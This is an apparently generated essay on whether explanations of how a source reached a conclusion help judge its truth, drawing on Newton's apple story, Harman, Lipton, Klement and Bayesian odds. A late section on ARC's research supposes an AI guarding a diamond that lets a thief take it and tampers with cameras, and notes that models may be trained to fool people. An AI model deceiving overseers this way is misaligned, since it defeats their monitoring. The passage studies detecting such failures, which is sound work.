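# Whether explanations of how a source reached a conclusion help you judge if it is true

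## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People get much of what they believe from others, including witnesses, doctors, reference books and, increasingly, AI systems. Along with a conclusion, they often get an explanation of how the other party reached it. Whether that explanation helps them judge if the conclusion is true is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. The question comes up in practice whenever a juror weighs an expert's testimony or a clinic buys diagnostic software. In this report, the *source* is the person, group or machine that states the conclusion, and the *recipient* is whoever must decide how far to believe it.

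The story of Isaac Newton's apple is a useful first case because it is familiar and the evidence for it is thin. The fullest account is in *Revised Memoir of Newton*, a manuscript of about 1752 by Newton's friend William Stukeley, a physician and antiquarian. Stukeley described a visit to Newton's lodgings in Kensington on 15 April 1726. After dinner the two men drank tea alone under some apple trees, and Newton said he had been in the same situation when the notion of gravitation came to him. An apple had fallen while he sat thinking, and he had asked himself why it should always drop straight down, never sideways or upwards. He concluded that the earth must draw the apple and the apple must draw the earth.

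Other accounts put the garden scene in 1666, so Newton was describing something that had happened sixty years earlier, and Stukeley's manuscript dates from a quarter of a century after Newton told him the story. Stukeley vouched for his stories only "as far as my memory will serve me". He had written about the same visit much sooner, in the summer of 1727. *Memoir of Newton, sent to Richard Mead in four instalments* records that Newton gave his birthday as Christmas Day 1642 and breakfasted on orange peel boiled in water, but it doesn't mention the apple. The omission is weak evidence against the story, since Stukeley was mostly collecting stories of Newton's boyhood. But he did add things that Newton had told him in person, and one might expect him to include the origin of the theory of gravitation if he included what Newton ate for breakfast.

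The remaining accounts help less than their number suggests, because nearly everything known about the apple is Newton's own word, passed on by others. John Conduitt, who had married Newton's niece, mentioned the apple in a parenthesis around 1728. Henry Pemberton, in a book on Newton's philosophy published that year, mentioned the garden but not the apple. Voltaire mentioned falling fruit, but he got the story from the niece, according to the Linda Hall Library. Simon Fraser University's *Falling Apple Story* quotes the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who thought that another version, by a writer named Greene, probably came from her too. *Newton's apple* (Johnston, 2010) notes that Newton seems to have told the story often but never written it down. He also had a motive for telling it. Robert Hooke had the basic features of gravitation by January 1680, several years before the first documentary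 evidence of Newton's efforts, and The National pointed out that an apple in 1666 would defeat Hooke's claim to have been first.

### Three readings of "why?"

Suppose somebody says that an apple fell in front of Newton in 1666, and a listener asks why. The listener may want to know why the apple fell. Its stalk gave way, and gravity pulled it down. This is an *explanation of the fact*, and giving one assumes that the apple did fall. The listener may instead want to know why Newton believed that it fell. Presumably he saw it, though a sceptic could answer that Newton had told the story so often that he came to remember it. An account of what caused a source to reach its conclusion is a *process explanation*. Or the listener may want reasons to think that any apple fell at all. Newton told several people that one did, and apples drop in orchards every autumn. These are *supporting reasons*,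 and they support the conclusion whether or not they influenced the source. Stukeley's manuscript, for example, gives a modern reader a reason to believe in the apple, though it cannot have been Newton's reason.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguished two of these requests. An *explanation-seeking* why-question normally presupposes that some statement p is true and asks what accounts for it. A *reason-seeking* or *epistemic* why-question leaves the truth of p open and asks for grounds to believe it. Hempel's examples of statements that invite reason-seeking questions include that a man must have died of a heart attack and that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music. He thought the phrasing "why should it be the case that p?" was misleading for such questions, and preferred "why should it be believed that p?" or "what reasons are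 there for believing that p?".

Hempel also held that any adequate answer to the explanation-seeking question is a potential answer to the reason-seeking one, because he thought an explanation was a kind of argument. In its basic form, statements of particular facts and general laws together entail a statement of what happened. Anyone who knew the facts and the laws should therefore have expected it to happen. Hempel used an example from John Dewey, who noticed while washing dishes that soap bubbles swelled from under some upturned tumblers and then shrank back. The hot glass had trapped cool air, which warmed and expanded, and then everything cooled. Someone who had not been in the kitchen, but who knew about the hot glass and the gas laws, could have worked out that the bubbles would swell.

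A potential explanation can account for an event that never happened. A weak stalk and the law of gravity explain the fall of a real apple, and they would explain the fall of a made-up one equally well. A recipient with no separate evidence about the stalk learns nothing from the explanation about whether the apple fell.

Hempel's pair has no separate category for "Why did Newton believe that the apple fell?", but the question is explanation-seeking. It presupposes that Newton believed the apple fell, not that it actually fell. A complete and correct answer can therefore leave us as unsure as before whether the apple fell.

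Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) made a similar division for machines in *Truthful AI*, which proposes standards to keep AI systems from stating falsehoods. When an AI system states S, a *rationalising explanation* shows why S is rational to believe by giving supporting reasons, such as an argument, evidence or a proof. A process explanation tells how the system came to believe S. It could be as short as "I found S on Wikipedia" or as long as an exhaustive description of the system's algorithms for reasoning. Process explanations should be *faithful*, meaning that they correctly report what produced the conclusion, and Evans and colleagues considered it a hard open problem to build state-of-the-art systems that give faithful ones. They also expected process explanations to make truthful systems easier to develop and certify, because they thought that knowing the source of a belief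 helps in evaluating it. That is plausible, but they said little about when or how much it helps. "I found it on Wikipedia" helps a recipient who has some idea how often Wikipedia is right, but even if faithful, it would be nearly useless to someone who had never heard of Wikipedia.

In ordinary speech, people often don't separate these meanings. A nurse tells a patient that the hospital will call her back for a second appointment. When the patient asks why, the nurse says, "Because the scan shows a shadow." She may mean that the shadow will cause the hospital to call, which explains the call itself. She may be explaining that she reached her conclusion by looking at the scan. Or she may be giving the patient a reason to expect the call, which the patient could check by asking to see the image. Often the sentence is correct on all three readings, so nobody notices that it has more than one.

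The sentence can easily be true on one reading and false on another, though. If the nurse in fact saw the recall letter in the out-tray, and mentions the shadow because it sounds more informative, the shadow is still the cause of the recall and a reason to expect it, but her sentence is false as an account of her own thinking. If she did reason from the shadow, but a doctor has since dismissed it as an old scar, her account of her thinking is accurate but the call never comes. With a different conclusion, one of the readings may be impossible. In "you have pneumonia because the scan shows a shadow", the shadow cannot explain the pneumonia, since if anything the pneumonia caused the shadow.

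### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science also distinguish how someone reached a conclusion from what supports it. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, observed that real thinking is vague and fluctuating and skips steps that a complete argument would need. He assigned its study to psychology. Epistemology, in his view, instead studies a *rational reconstruction*, a set of justifiable steps that leads from the same starting point to the same conclusion. The closest everyday equivalent is a mathematician's published proof, which may look nothing like the way she found it. Reichenbach named the two sides of this distinction the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*.

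Conduitt's story about Newton includes both the discovery of an idea and a test of it. The musing in the garden belongs to discovery. Conduitt then described a calculation to test whether the power that pulls down apples, if it reaches as far as the moon, could keep the moon in its orbit. Newton had no books with him and used the common estimate of 60 English miles to a degree of latitude. The right figure is about 69½, so his earth was about 14 per cent too small, and the result did not agree with the theory. When he repeated the calculation with a later French measurement, it did. Someone who thinks Newton made up the story about the apple can still check the calculation, which is equally good evidence whether or not the story is true.

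*On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht 2018) recounts how philosophers of science used the distinction for years to separate their work from that of historians and sociologists, and how some of them rejected it after Thomas Kuhn. The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene has tried to save a "lean" version, which consists of two questions about any claim p: how did someone come to accept p, and is p justified? Aufrecht objects on historical grounds that Reichenbach's reconstruction was still a description of the scientist's argument and could contain logical errors. Reichenbach treated judging whether the argument is any good as a further task, outside the two contexts.

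Her reading matters for a recipient because a source's tidy statement of its reasons may be a reconstruction of reasoning the source never did, and it may also be a bad argument. The recipient has to check for each separately. The lean version distinguishes two questions but allows that the answer to one may bear on the other. The *genetic fallacy* is accepting or dismissing a claim merely because of where it came from, but it doesn't follow that origins are never evidence.

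### Reliability and justification

*Reliability* is how often a method or source gives true conclusions in a stated range of cases. The definition includes the range because a radiologist who is nearly always right about chests may be mediocre on knees. *Justification* is whatever makes a belief proper to hold when the aim is truth, and philosophers have long disputed what that requires. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is internal to the thinker, such as the reasons she can find by reflection. Externalists hold that it can depend partly on other things, such as whether the method behind the belief is reliable.

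The philosopher Laurence BonJour devised a case to argue for internalism. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was plainly unjustified, but some externalists disagree. Someone deciding whether to believe Norman can largely avoid this dispute. Whether or not Norman's own belief is justified, a person who had checked a long run of his claims and found them correct would have good reason to believe that the President is in New York.

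Epistemologists also distinguish having a justification for a belief from holding the belief because of that justification. Alice may have evidence that house prices will rise but never have drawn a conclusion from it. Or she may have the same evidence but base her belief that prices will rise on a horoscope. Her evidence is a good supporting reason in both cases, and only a process explanation would reveal the horoscope. It is not obvious whether the horoscope should worry someone who has seen the evidence.

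### Updating on what a source says

For a recipient all this comes down to how confident to be, and probability theory gives a standard way to keep the accounts. The *prior* is the probability that the recipient gives to p before some piece of evidence arrives. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of getting that evidence if p is true, divided by the probability of getting it if p is false. The *posterior* is the probability of p once the evidence is in. The rule that links them is simplest in odds:

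posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Invented figures for the nurse example show how the calculation works. The hospital calls back 20 of every 100 patients who have this scan, so the prior is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Before the patients go home, the nurse tells 80 per cent of those who will be called back that this will happen. She mistakenly tells 10 per cent of the others the same thing. The likelihood ratio is 80/10 = 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and the probability of a callback rises from 20 per cent to about 67 per cent. Counting patients gives the same result. The nurse tells 16 of the 20 correctly and 8 of the 80 wrongly, so she is right about 16 of the 24 patients she tells, or two thirds.

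A ratio of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A nurse who told 80 per cent of patients "they will call you back", regardless of whether they would get a call, would have a ratio of 1, however sincere she was.

The same reasoning applies to the apple story. The ratio for Newton's testimony depends partly on how likely he would have been to tell the story if no apple had fallen. His rivalry with Hooke makes that more likely, which lowers the ratio towards 1. A reader also can't multiply in a separate ratio for each retelling, as though each came from an independent witness, because they all trace back to Newton in his old age and his household.

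An explanation is evidence, and it usually comes after the source has stated the conclusion. When the nurse mentions the shadow, the patient already puts the probability of being called back at 67 per cent. The effect of the explanation then depends on how much more probable it is that a nurse who has said "they will call you back" would have reached that conclusion in this way if she is right than if she is wrong. Sometimes it is no more probable, because something the recipient already knows *screens off* the explanation, meaning that once she knows it, the explanation makes no difference to how likely p is.

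A is the fact that the source says p, and E is what the recipient learns about why the source says it. Before hearing the explanation, the recipient's confidence in p is the probability of p given A. Afterwards, it should be the probability of p given both A and E. The question is when learning why the source says p should change her confidence in p, and in which direction.

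## Asking whether the fact helped cause the belief

A wet street is evidence of rain because rain is the most likely cause. Newton's belief that an apple fell may be evidence of the fall in the same way, if a falling apple is the most likely cause of his belief. Philosophers call this reasoning *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. It is the best case for thinking that a process explanation bears on truth, because an account of how Newton came to his belief would show whether the fall was among the causes, and if it was, the belief is true.

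### The physicist and the burning cat

The philosopher Gilbert Harman turned the idea into a test in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of his book *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He imagined a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave trails of vapour. The physicist sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." A proton may have left the trail. But the physicist's training, theory and expectations about the apparatus, which Harman called a psychological "set", might explain the thought without a proton. Harman held that the thought is evidence of a proton only to the extent that it is reasonable to include a proton in the explanation, so it is no evidence if the psychological set alone would explain it equally well.

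Harman compared the physicist with somebody who comes round a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and light it, and at once thinks that this is wrong. To explain her thought, we can reasonably assume that the children really did set fire to a cat. But Harman saw no need to assume that the act was wrong, since her moral principles would produce the thought either way. So her reaction is good evidence that a cat was burning but, if Harman is right, no evidence about morality. He considered whether the children might have done it *because* it was wrong, which would make the wrongness one of the causes of her thought. He answered that their belief that it was wrong would be enough to explain what they did.

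The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon rejected the moral half of this argument, and the course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) summarise his reply. He argued that moral facts do explain things. On his view, if the act had not been wrong, it would have had to differ in some other way. Perhaps the cat would have felt nothing, and then the onlooker would not have thought the act wrong. This reply assumes a moral principle, that the cat's pain is what makes the act wrong. It will satisfy people who already believe that, but somebody who doubts that any act is wrong can object to the assumption.

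A recipient can use the test without settling that dispute. Harman pointed out that "observation" may mean what somebody observes or the event of observing it. If the act was wrong, then its wrongness, an observation in the first sense, supports the principle that causing needless suffering is wrong. But a recipient usually starts with an observation in the second sense. She knows that the source thinks or says that p, and she has to work out whether p helped cause the source to think or say it.

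### Believing what people say

In *The Epistemology of Testimony*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (1998) applied the same reasoning to testimony. He suggested that we infer that what an informant said is true if and only if its truth is part of the best explanation of her having said it. The inference has two stages, which Harman had already described in a passage quoted in the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*. The listener first infers that the speaker says it because she believes it, and not because she has something to gain or has muddled her words. He then infers that she believes it because she witnessed it, and not because she hallucinated or misremembered. Either inference can fail on its own, since a speaker can be sincere but mistaken, or well informed but lying.

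Lipton suggested that people accept most testimony by default, and start asking why somebody said a thing when the content or the situation makes them suspicious. The method may therefore take less work in ordinary life than it seems to. For example, a traveller who is told that a return ticket to Sheffield costs thirty-six pounds simply believes it. But Lipton, following the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, noted that the traveller would not have believed thirty-six pence or thirty-six thousand pounds. He seems to be monitoring what he hears for plausibility without noticing.

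Lipton argued that the traveller can explain why the clerk said "thirty-six pounds" without first knowing whether the ticket costs that much. The traveller may judge that she is unlikely to be mistaken or to lie about fares, because she sells tickets all day and gains nothing by misquoting the price. He infers the price from these facts about her, so he doesn't have to assume it.

The account also makes sense of some conflicting advice about witnesses. Agreement between witnesses is reassuring, but it can also be a sign of collusion or of a shared, unreliable source. Whether it should reassure us depends on what best explains it. The retellings of the apple story, for example, agree because they share a source.

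The account's weak point is the word "best". If the best explanation is just the likeliest one, Lipton admitted, the account is close to trivial, since it tells the recipient to believe whatever is probably true. He hoped to show that people judge which explanation is likeliest by asking which would give them the most understanding if it were correct. He called this the "loveliest" explanation and conceded that working out the details for testimony would be very hard. The story of Newton's apple is a reason to be wary of this idea. It gives a lovely explanation of how Newton came to think about gravitation, which is probably why people keep repeating it despite the thin evidence for it.

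### Explanations that assume the conclusion

Suppose a reader asks why Newton believed that an apple fell, and somebody answers, "Because he saw it fall." This sounds like excellent evidence. But nobody can see an apple fall unless an apple falls, so anyone who accepts the answer has already accepted the conclusion. If an explanation E entails p, then

P(E) ≤ P(p)

and the recipient can never be more confident of the explanation than she is of p. A reader who gives the fall a probability of 70 per cent can give "he saw it fall" 70 per cent at most, and she should give it less if she thinks that Newton might only have heard the apple land.

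Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, set this out as an argument scheme: someone believes p, the belief results from a chain of causes that includes the fact that p, and therefore p is true. The scheme is valid but close to useless, because anyone who has established the second premise must already have established p. In Klement's improved version, the second premise is only that such a chain would be the best explanation of the belief. The recipient can then start with only the fact that somebody believes p and infer p as the probable cause.

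Klement allowed that the improved version is still somewhat open to the same complaint, since it may be hard to argue that the fact is the best explanation without presupposing it. In Newton's case, the rival explanations are that he misremembered after sixty years and that he made the story up to get ahead of Hooke. Apples often fall in orchards, and people usually remember striking moments of their own lives fairly well, which favours a real fall over these rivals. A reader has to know such things from somewhere other than the sentence "he saw it fall", however sincerely somebody offers it.

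An explanation can also leave open whether the belief is true. "Newton believed that an apple fell because a certain image formed on his retina" could be true whether or not an apple fell. Harman remarked that, in one sense, a person sees only a pattern of light on the retina, and that what she takes it for depends on theories she already holds. A boy dropping a ball of the right size and colour might have produced the same pattern. To infer from the image that an apple fell, the reader also needs a premise about how often such images come from falling apples. If they do 95 per cent of the time, and she has no other evidence, she should be 95 per cent confident that an apple fell.

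That premise is about reliability, and Klement also has a scheme for it. If a process produced the belief, and that process gives true beliefs much more often than false ones, then the belief is probably true. His example is someone with 20/20 vision looking at a medium-sized object from three to ten feet away in broad daylight. This argument doesn't presuppose its conclusion, but it requires knowing that eyesight is reliable under those conditions, and no description of the retina, however detailed, contains that information.

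In practice, a speaker who says "I saw it" claims both that he had the experience of watching an apple fall and that the experience was accurate. The recipient can accept the first claim and keep an open mind about the second. The first claim is useful because it distinguishes Newton, who claimed to have been in the garden, from Voltaire, who had the story from Newton's niece.

### The genetic fallacy

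Many logic textbooks warn students against all such reasoning, calling it the genetic fallacy. The American Philosophical Association's blog attributes the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Klement dates it to the 1920s or 1930s and says it originally meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the theory's history. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) similarly traces the traditional view to Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification, with the fallacy being to confuse the two. Later textbooks broadened the term to cover almost any judgement of a belief by its origins.

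Some of these judgements are bad. Klement's example is a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. It doesn't follow that the position is wrong. If she had adopted it even though it badly hurt her campaign, we might admire her for that, but it wouldn't follow that the position was right.

Another standard example is the argument that smoking bans must be bad because the Nazis had one. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) explains that this argument fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, which people would have found even if the Nazis had never existed. Given the medical evidence, the origin of the ban is no longer relevant to whether such bans are bad. But someone who hears a claim often has no independent evidence for or against it, only the fact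 that a particular person believes it. Where that belief came from is then one of the most useful things she could learn.

Klement noticed that reasoning about how a belief was produced supports beliefs more easily than it refutes them. Learning that the process was reliable gives us a reason to think the belief true, but learning that it was unreliable usually gives us no reason to think the belief false, because most unreliable processes are haphazard. His example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and so is right half the time.

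In the last section's example, the nurse's word normally raises a patient's confidence in a callback from 20 to about 67 per cent. Suppose the patient finds out that this time the nurse consulted an eight-ball that gives "yes" half the time. Over 100 patients, it would give "yes" to 10 of the 20 whom the hospital will call and "no" to 40 of the other 80, so it would be right about 50. But only 10 of the 50 patients who got a "yes" would receive a call. The patient should therefore go back to 20 per cent, where she was before the nurse spoke, rather than stay at 67 or go to 50 or zero.

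The explanation could push her below 20 per cent only by showing that the nurse's method tends to give wrong answers. Klement called such methods anti-reliable and thought them rare, though he made an exception for teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. Another example would be a nurse who had mixed up the trays for recalls and discharges. A patient who knew about the mix-up could usually get the right answer by reversing the nurse's.

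### Debunking arguments

A *debunking explanation* is a process explanation that removes or weakens the reason to treat someone's belief as evidence. The eight-ball is a simple example. A more ambitious one, common in philosophy, is that evolution gave people their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors cooperate and raise children. If so, people would have had the same beliefs whatever the moral truth was, so the beliefs are no evidence of it.

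In *You Just Believe That Because...* (2010), the philosopher Roger White examined whether origins like these undermine a belief by themselves. One of his examples is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, where students mostly accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact that students at Harvard mostly rejected. Cohen suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, which disturbed him. White doubted that the accident of where Cohen studied could directly undermine his view. He thought such discoveries matter mainly when they give a person evidence that she is unreliable, or draw her attention to people who disagree with her and are as well placed to judge.

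Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke defended a stricter requirement, which they called an *explanatory constraint*, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (2020). Roughly, if someone thinks that the facts about a subject do nothing to explain her beliefs about it, and that her beliefs do nothing to explain the facts, she is rationally committed to giving up those beliefs. The "minimalists" of the title reply that she can admit this lack of explanation and still keep her beliefs, unless the debunker also shows that they are probably false or could easily have been false.

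In a made-up case, a woman believes that a distant star has exactly seven planets, then learns that a pill gave her the belief and that the number of planets had no influence on the pill. She can't defend the belief by reasoning that the star does have seven planets and that the pill therefore works, because that argument assumes the belief is true. Some replies to the evolutionary argument look rather similar. One is that survival is good and evolution made people believe that it is, so evolution led them to the truth.

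Defenders of morality reply that everyone reasons like this somewhere. People use their eyes to find out how well eyes work, and if nobody may rely on a faculty while checking it, no faculty will pass. This reply has some force, but the two cases differ on the point Harman cared about, which is whether the fact helps cause the belief. When people use their eyes to study eyesight, they find that objects reflect light into the eye and so help produce beliefs about those objects. They could have found that their eyes misled them, and sometimes they do, as with optical illusions. No such account supports the beliefs the pill produces, and Sturgeon and Harman disagreed about whether one supports moral beliefs.

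A recipient faces an easier question than the believer does. Korman and Locke ask what a person should do about her own convictions, which may be hard to give up. The recipient only has to decide whether to treat someone else's conviction as evidence. If she learns that the facts had no connection with that conviction, she can set it aside and rely on whatever other evidence she has.

### Facts that cause no beliefs

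The cases so far have concerned something that had already happened and could therefore have caused a belief, but many conclusions don't. If a gardener says that an apple will fall tomorrow, tomorrow's fall can't have caused today's belief. Someone who applied Harman's test strictly would have to ignore every forecast, and under the explanatory constraint, as I've just put it, nobody should hold any belief about the future.

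The usual fix is to also accept cases where the belief and the fact share a cause. A weak stalk, for example, can both make the gardener expect a fall and cause it. Klement has a scheme for this too, in which the belief that p results from some state of affairs q that makes p likely. One of his other examples fits it. In 2002, he imagined being sure that the 2004 Olympics would be in Athens without remembering how he came to think so. The Games had not happened yet, so they could not have caused his belief. But the International Olympic Committee's choice of Athens in 1997 led to both the news reports that people absorbed and the Games themselves.

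Generalisations raise a different difficulty, because they cover cases that haven't affected the believer. Somebody who believes that all unsupported apples fall has watched a few of them, and the next century's apples have had no effect on her. Harman's chain of explanation runs from the physical theory to the proton, then to the trail, and then to the physicist's thought. A law of gravity might similarly explain the falls she saw and give her reason to expect the rest. But some generalisations don't explain the observations that support them. Harman himself conceded that a strict version of his test was too strong, because hypotheses about the average American citizen never explain what we observe about any particular American, yet we can get evidence for them. A statistician's belief about how far the average American drives comes from the individual drivers in her sample. How likely it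 is to be true of the whole country depends on how she chose them.

Mathematics is an even harder case because, as Harman observed, nobody can be in causal contact with the number 12, so 5 + 7 = 12 can't cause a belief the way a proton can. He suggested that observation supports mathematics indirectly, because scientists need mathematics to explain what they observe. That may be a good reason to trust arithmetic in general, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether a student has multiplied 83 by 97 correctly. If the student used a pocket calculator, the process explanation describes circuits and a display. The recipient also needs to know that engineers designed those circuits to follow the rules of multiplication, and that the calculator works.

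It makes no sense to ask what the student would have believed if 83 × 97 were not 8,051, but the recipient can still be unsure of the answer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of an observer who puts a 50 per cent chance on the trillionth digit of pi being even. The digit is fixed, and the probability reflects what the observer has been able to work out. A recipient in that position can ask how often this student, with this calculator, gets such calculations right.

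These cases call for a weaker test than Harman's. A source's belief is evidence for p when the best explanation of how the source came to hold it makes p more probable than before. An explanation can pass this test if the fact helped cause the belief, if the two share a common cause, or if the source relied on a fair sample or a sound method of calculation. Each kind of explanation needs a premise about how the belief is connected to the fact, and the recipient must have some reason to accept that premise besides the source's belief.

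### Explaining an AI system's accuracy

ARC, a group that works on making AI systems safe, faces the same puzzle. Its researchers want to find mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave and use them to predict when a network will misbehave. People could not read these explanations, but other programs could use them. Testing can show that a model is accurate on the questions in the test. ARC hopes that an explanation of *why* it is accurate would also show when it will stop being accurate, for instance because it gives true answers only when its input looks like training.

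David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised the difficulty in 2025 in a series of posts that ARC recommended to people who wanted to understand objections to its plans. Suppose an AI system solves problems by running code in a Python interpreter or searching the internet. A full explanation of its success would have to include why the interpreter works and what is on the internet, and nobody can extract all of that from the model's internal workings. ARC's researchers had concluded that the explanation should contain as much information about the outside world as the model contains. Matolcsi objected that an explanation limited to what the AI believes about the world seems to explain why the AI *believes* that it will be accurate. He understood ARC to want an explanation of the accuracy itself, and he never saw how the two aims fit together.

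The reply came in 2026, almost certainly from Paul Christiano. Its writer mentions being back at ARC, and Christiano (2026) announced in *Returning to ARC* that he had returned as executive director. The writer replied that ARC does want to explain the accuracy, and that the explanation has to include facts about the environment, such as that typing an expression into the calculator gives an accurate result. ARC would learn those facts from data, much as the model did, and judge them by how well they predict. It would then take them as given and explain the rest from the model's own computations.

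This answer is reasonable and has the same form as the answer about the retina. The model's computations correspond to the image, and the fact about the calculator is the premise that connects those computations with the truth. Christiano proposed to establish that premise separately rather than get it out of the model. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives a reason for treating the two parts differently. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped the natural world for that purpose. Researchers can therefore learn about the world by sampling it, but they can't safely assume that the model will keep behaving as it did in the samples.

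The reason is less convincing when the environment contains other agents. Matolcsi pointed out that people often explain events by goals. For example, a shopper expects food on the shelves because the staff are competent and their job is to put it there. Matolcsi imagined an AI system guarding a diamond watched by cameras. The cameras might show a diamond because the AI wants them to and is very capable. That explanation would work just as well if the AI had let a thief take the diamond and then tampered with the cameras. By Harman's test, the picture is evidence of a diamond only if the diamond is part of the explanation for the picture, and an explanation based only on the AI's goal does not establish whether it is. Christiano agreed that if an AI system hands its work to a second one, people will remain uncertain whether they can trust the second.

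ARC hopes to develop a method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, for telling whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has yet managed to state the hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. Christiano put the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

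## Working out how much an explanation can add

After the nurse says "they will call you back", the patient thinks there is a 67 per cent chance that this is true. Learning about the shadow on the scan helps her judge the nurse's claim only if it changes that estimate.

### When an explanation makes no difference

If A is the fact that the source said p, and E is the explanation, then A screens off E from p when

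P(p | A and E) = P(p | A)

The explanation should change the recipient's confidence only if the two sides differ. To find out whether they do, she can use the odds rule again, starting from her odds once she has heard the conclusion and multiplying them by

P(E | A and p) / P(E | A and not p)

This ratio compares how often the explanation holds when the source says p and is right with how often it holds when the source says p and is wrong. Suppose the nurse says that she read the scan on the computer by the window, not the one by the door. Even if this is true, she will have used the window computer as often when she was right as when she was wrong if the screens are equally good. The ratio is then 1, and the patient's confidence should stay at 67 per cent. If the patient knows that the window screen is cracked, the same remark should lower it. Whether A screens off E therefore depends on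 what else the recipient knows.

The philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, applied this test to inference to the best explanation. They took the probability that someone smoked heavily before the age of 50, given that he got lung cancer afterwards. Doctors can estimate it by counting patients. The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that a gene might cause both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer, in which case the smoking would not explain the cancer. But the count is the same whether or not Fisher was right. Someone who already has the figure, and then learns that smoking does explain lung cancer, should keep the figure. Roche and Sober thought that the same holds for learning that an explanation would be "lovely", the quality that Lipton hoped would guide people to the truth. A critic, Climenhaga, argued that their thesis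 gives the wrong verdict about a slightly different smoking case, and they defended it in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*

Process explanations can be useful even if Roche and Sober are right. The fact that smoking causes lung cancer applies to every patient in the count, so it can't help pick out the smokers. But an account of how a nurse reached one conclusion may apply to only some of her conclusions. If she is right more often when she reasons in some ways than in others, knowing how she reached this conclusion helps you judge whether it is true.

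### A source with two methods

Imagine a source that is right 90 per cent of the time. In 80 per cent of cases it uses a sound method, which is right 98 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent it takes a shortcut, which is right only 58 per cent of the time. The overall figure comes from

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.784 + 0.116 = 0.90

The recipient knows these figures and starts out thinking that p is as likely to be true as false. Each method is as likely to err when p is true as when it is false, and the source's choice of method doesn't depend on whether p is true. The source also reports its method truthfully, which real sources don't always do.

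Over 1,000 such questions, p is true in 500 and false in 500. The source says p in 500 of them:

| Method | Says p and is right | Says p and is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method | 392 | 8 | 98% |
| Shortcut | 58 | 42 | 58% |
| Either | 450 | 50 | 90% |

A recipient who hears only "p" should be 90 per cent confident. If she then learns that the source used the sound method, she should go up to 98 per cent, and if she learns that it took the shortcut, she should drop to 58. The odds rule gives the same answers. The source used the sound method in 392 of the 450 cases where it said p and was right, or 87 per cent, and in 8 of the 50 cases where it said p and was wrong, or 16 per cent. The ratio of those two rates is about 5.4, so learning that the source used the sound method raises her odds from 9 to 1 to 49 to 1, which is 98 per cent.

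The report is useful because one method is right 98 per cent of the time and the other 58 per cent, and she already knows this. If both were right 90 per cent of the time, an equally true and detailed report would leave her at 90 per cent. A recipient who hears "I used the sound method" without knowing how well either method works learns only what the method is called.

The explanation matters more when the conclusion is surprising. If the probability of p starts at 20 per cent instead of 50, hearing the source say p raises it to about 69 per cent. It also raises the chance that the source took the shortcut from 20 to about 35 per cent, because the shortcut produces most of the false alarms. Learning which method the source used then moves the probability of p down to about 26 per cent if it took the shortcut, or up to about 92 per cent if it didn't. The gap between those figures is much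 wider than when p started at 50 per cent.

### Confidence does not rise on average

Before the source reveals its method, the recipient with the even prior can calculate that she has an 80 per cent chance of ending up at 0.98 and a 20 per cent chance of ending up at 0.58. The weighted average is 0.90, the same as her current probability.

This holds for any explanation, because

P(p | A) = P(E | A) × P(p | A and E) + P(not E | A) × P(p | A and not E)

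Given A, the first product is the probability that p and E are both true, and the second is the probability that p is true and E is false. Together they cover every way for p to be true, so they add up to P(p | A). The rule is called *conservation of expected evidence*. An explanation can be very likely to raise her confidence, but only if the less likely disappointment would lower it by a correspondingly large amount. Here she has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 8 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing 32, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 6.4 points.

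In 1631, Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described judges who broke this rule. They took a bad life as a sign of guilt, but they also took a good life as one, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. If a good life is evidence of witchcraft, though, a bad life has to be evidence against it. Someone who trusts a source more no matter what explanation it gives is making the same mistake. They should either have trusted the source more to begin with or trust it less now.

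The averages in the rule are based on the recipient's own beliefs, so a colleague who knows that the source is better than the recipient thinks can reasonably expect its explanations to raise the recipient's confidence. But a company that sells diagnostic software has reason to boast that its explanations make doctors trust the software more only if doctors trusted it too little before.

The explanation still tends to move the recipient towards the truth. When the source says p, learning the method leaves her about 93 per cent confident in p on average if the source is right, and about 64 per cent if it is wrong. She can't tell in advance which case she is in, so her own forecast of her confidence stays at 90 per cent.

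### When it changes a decision

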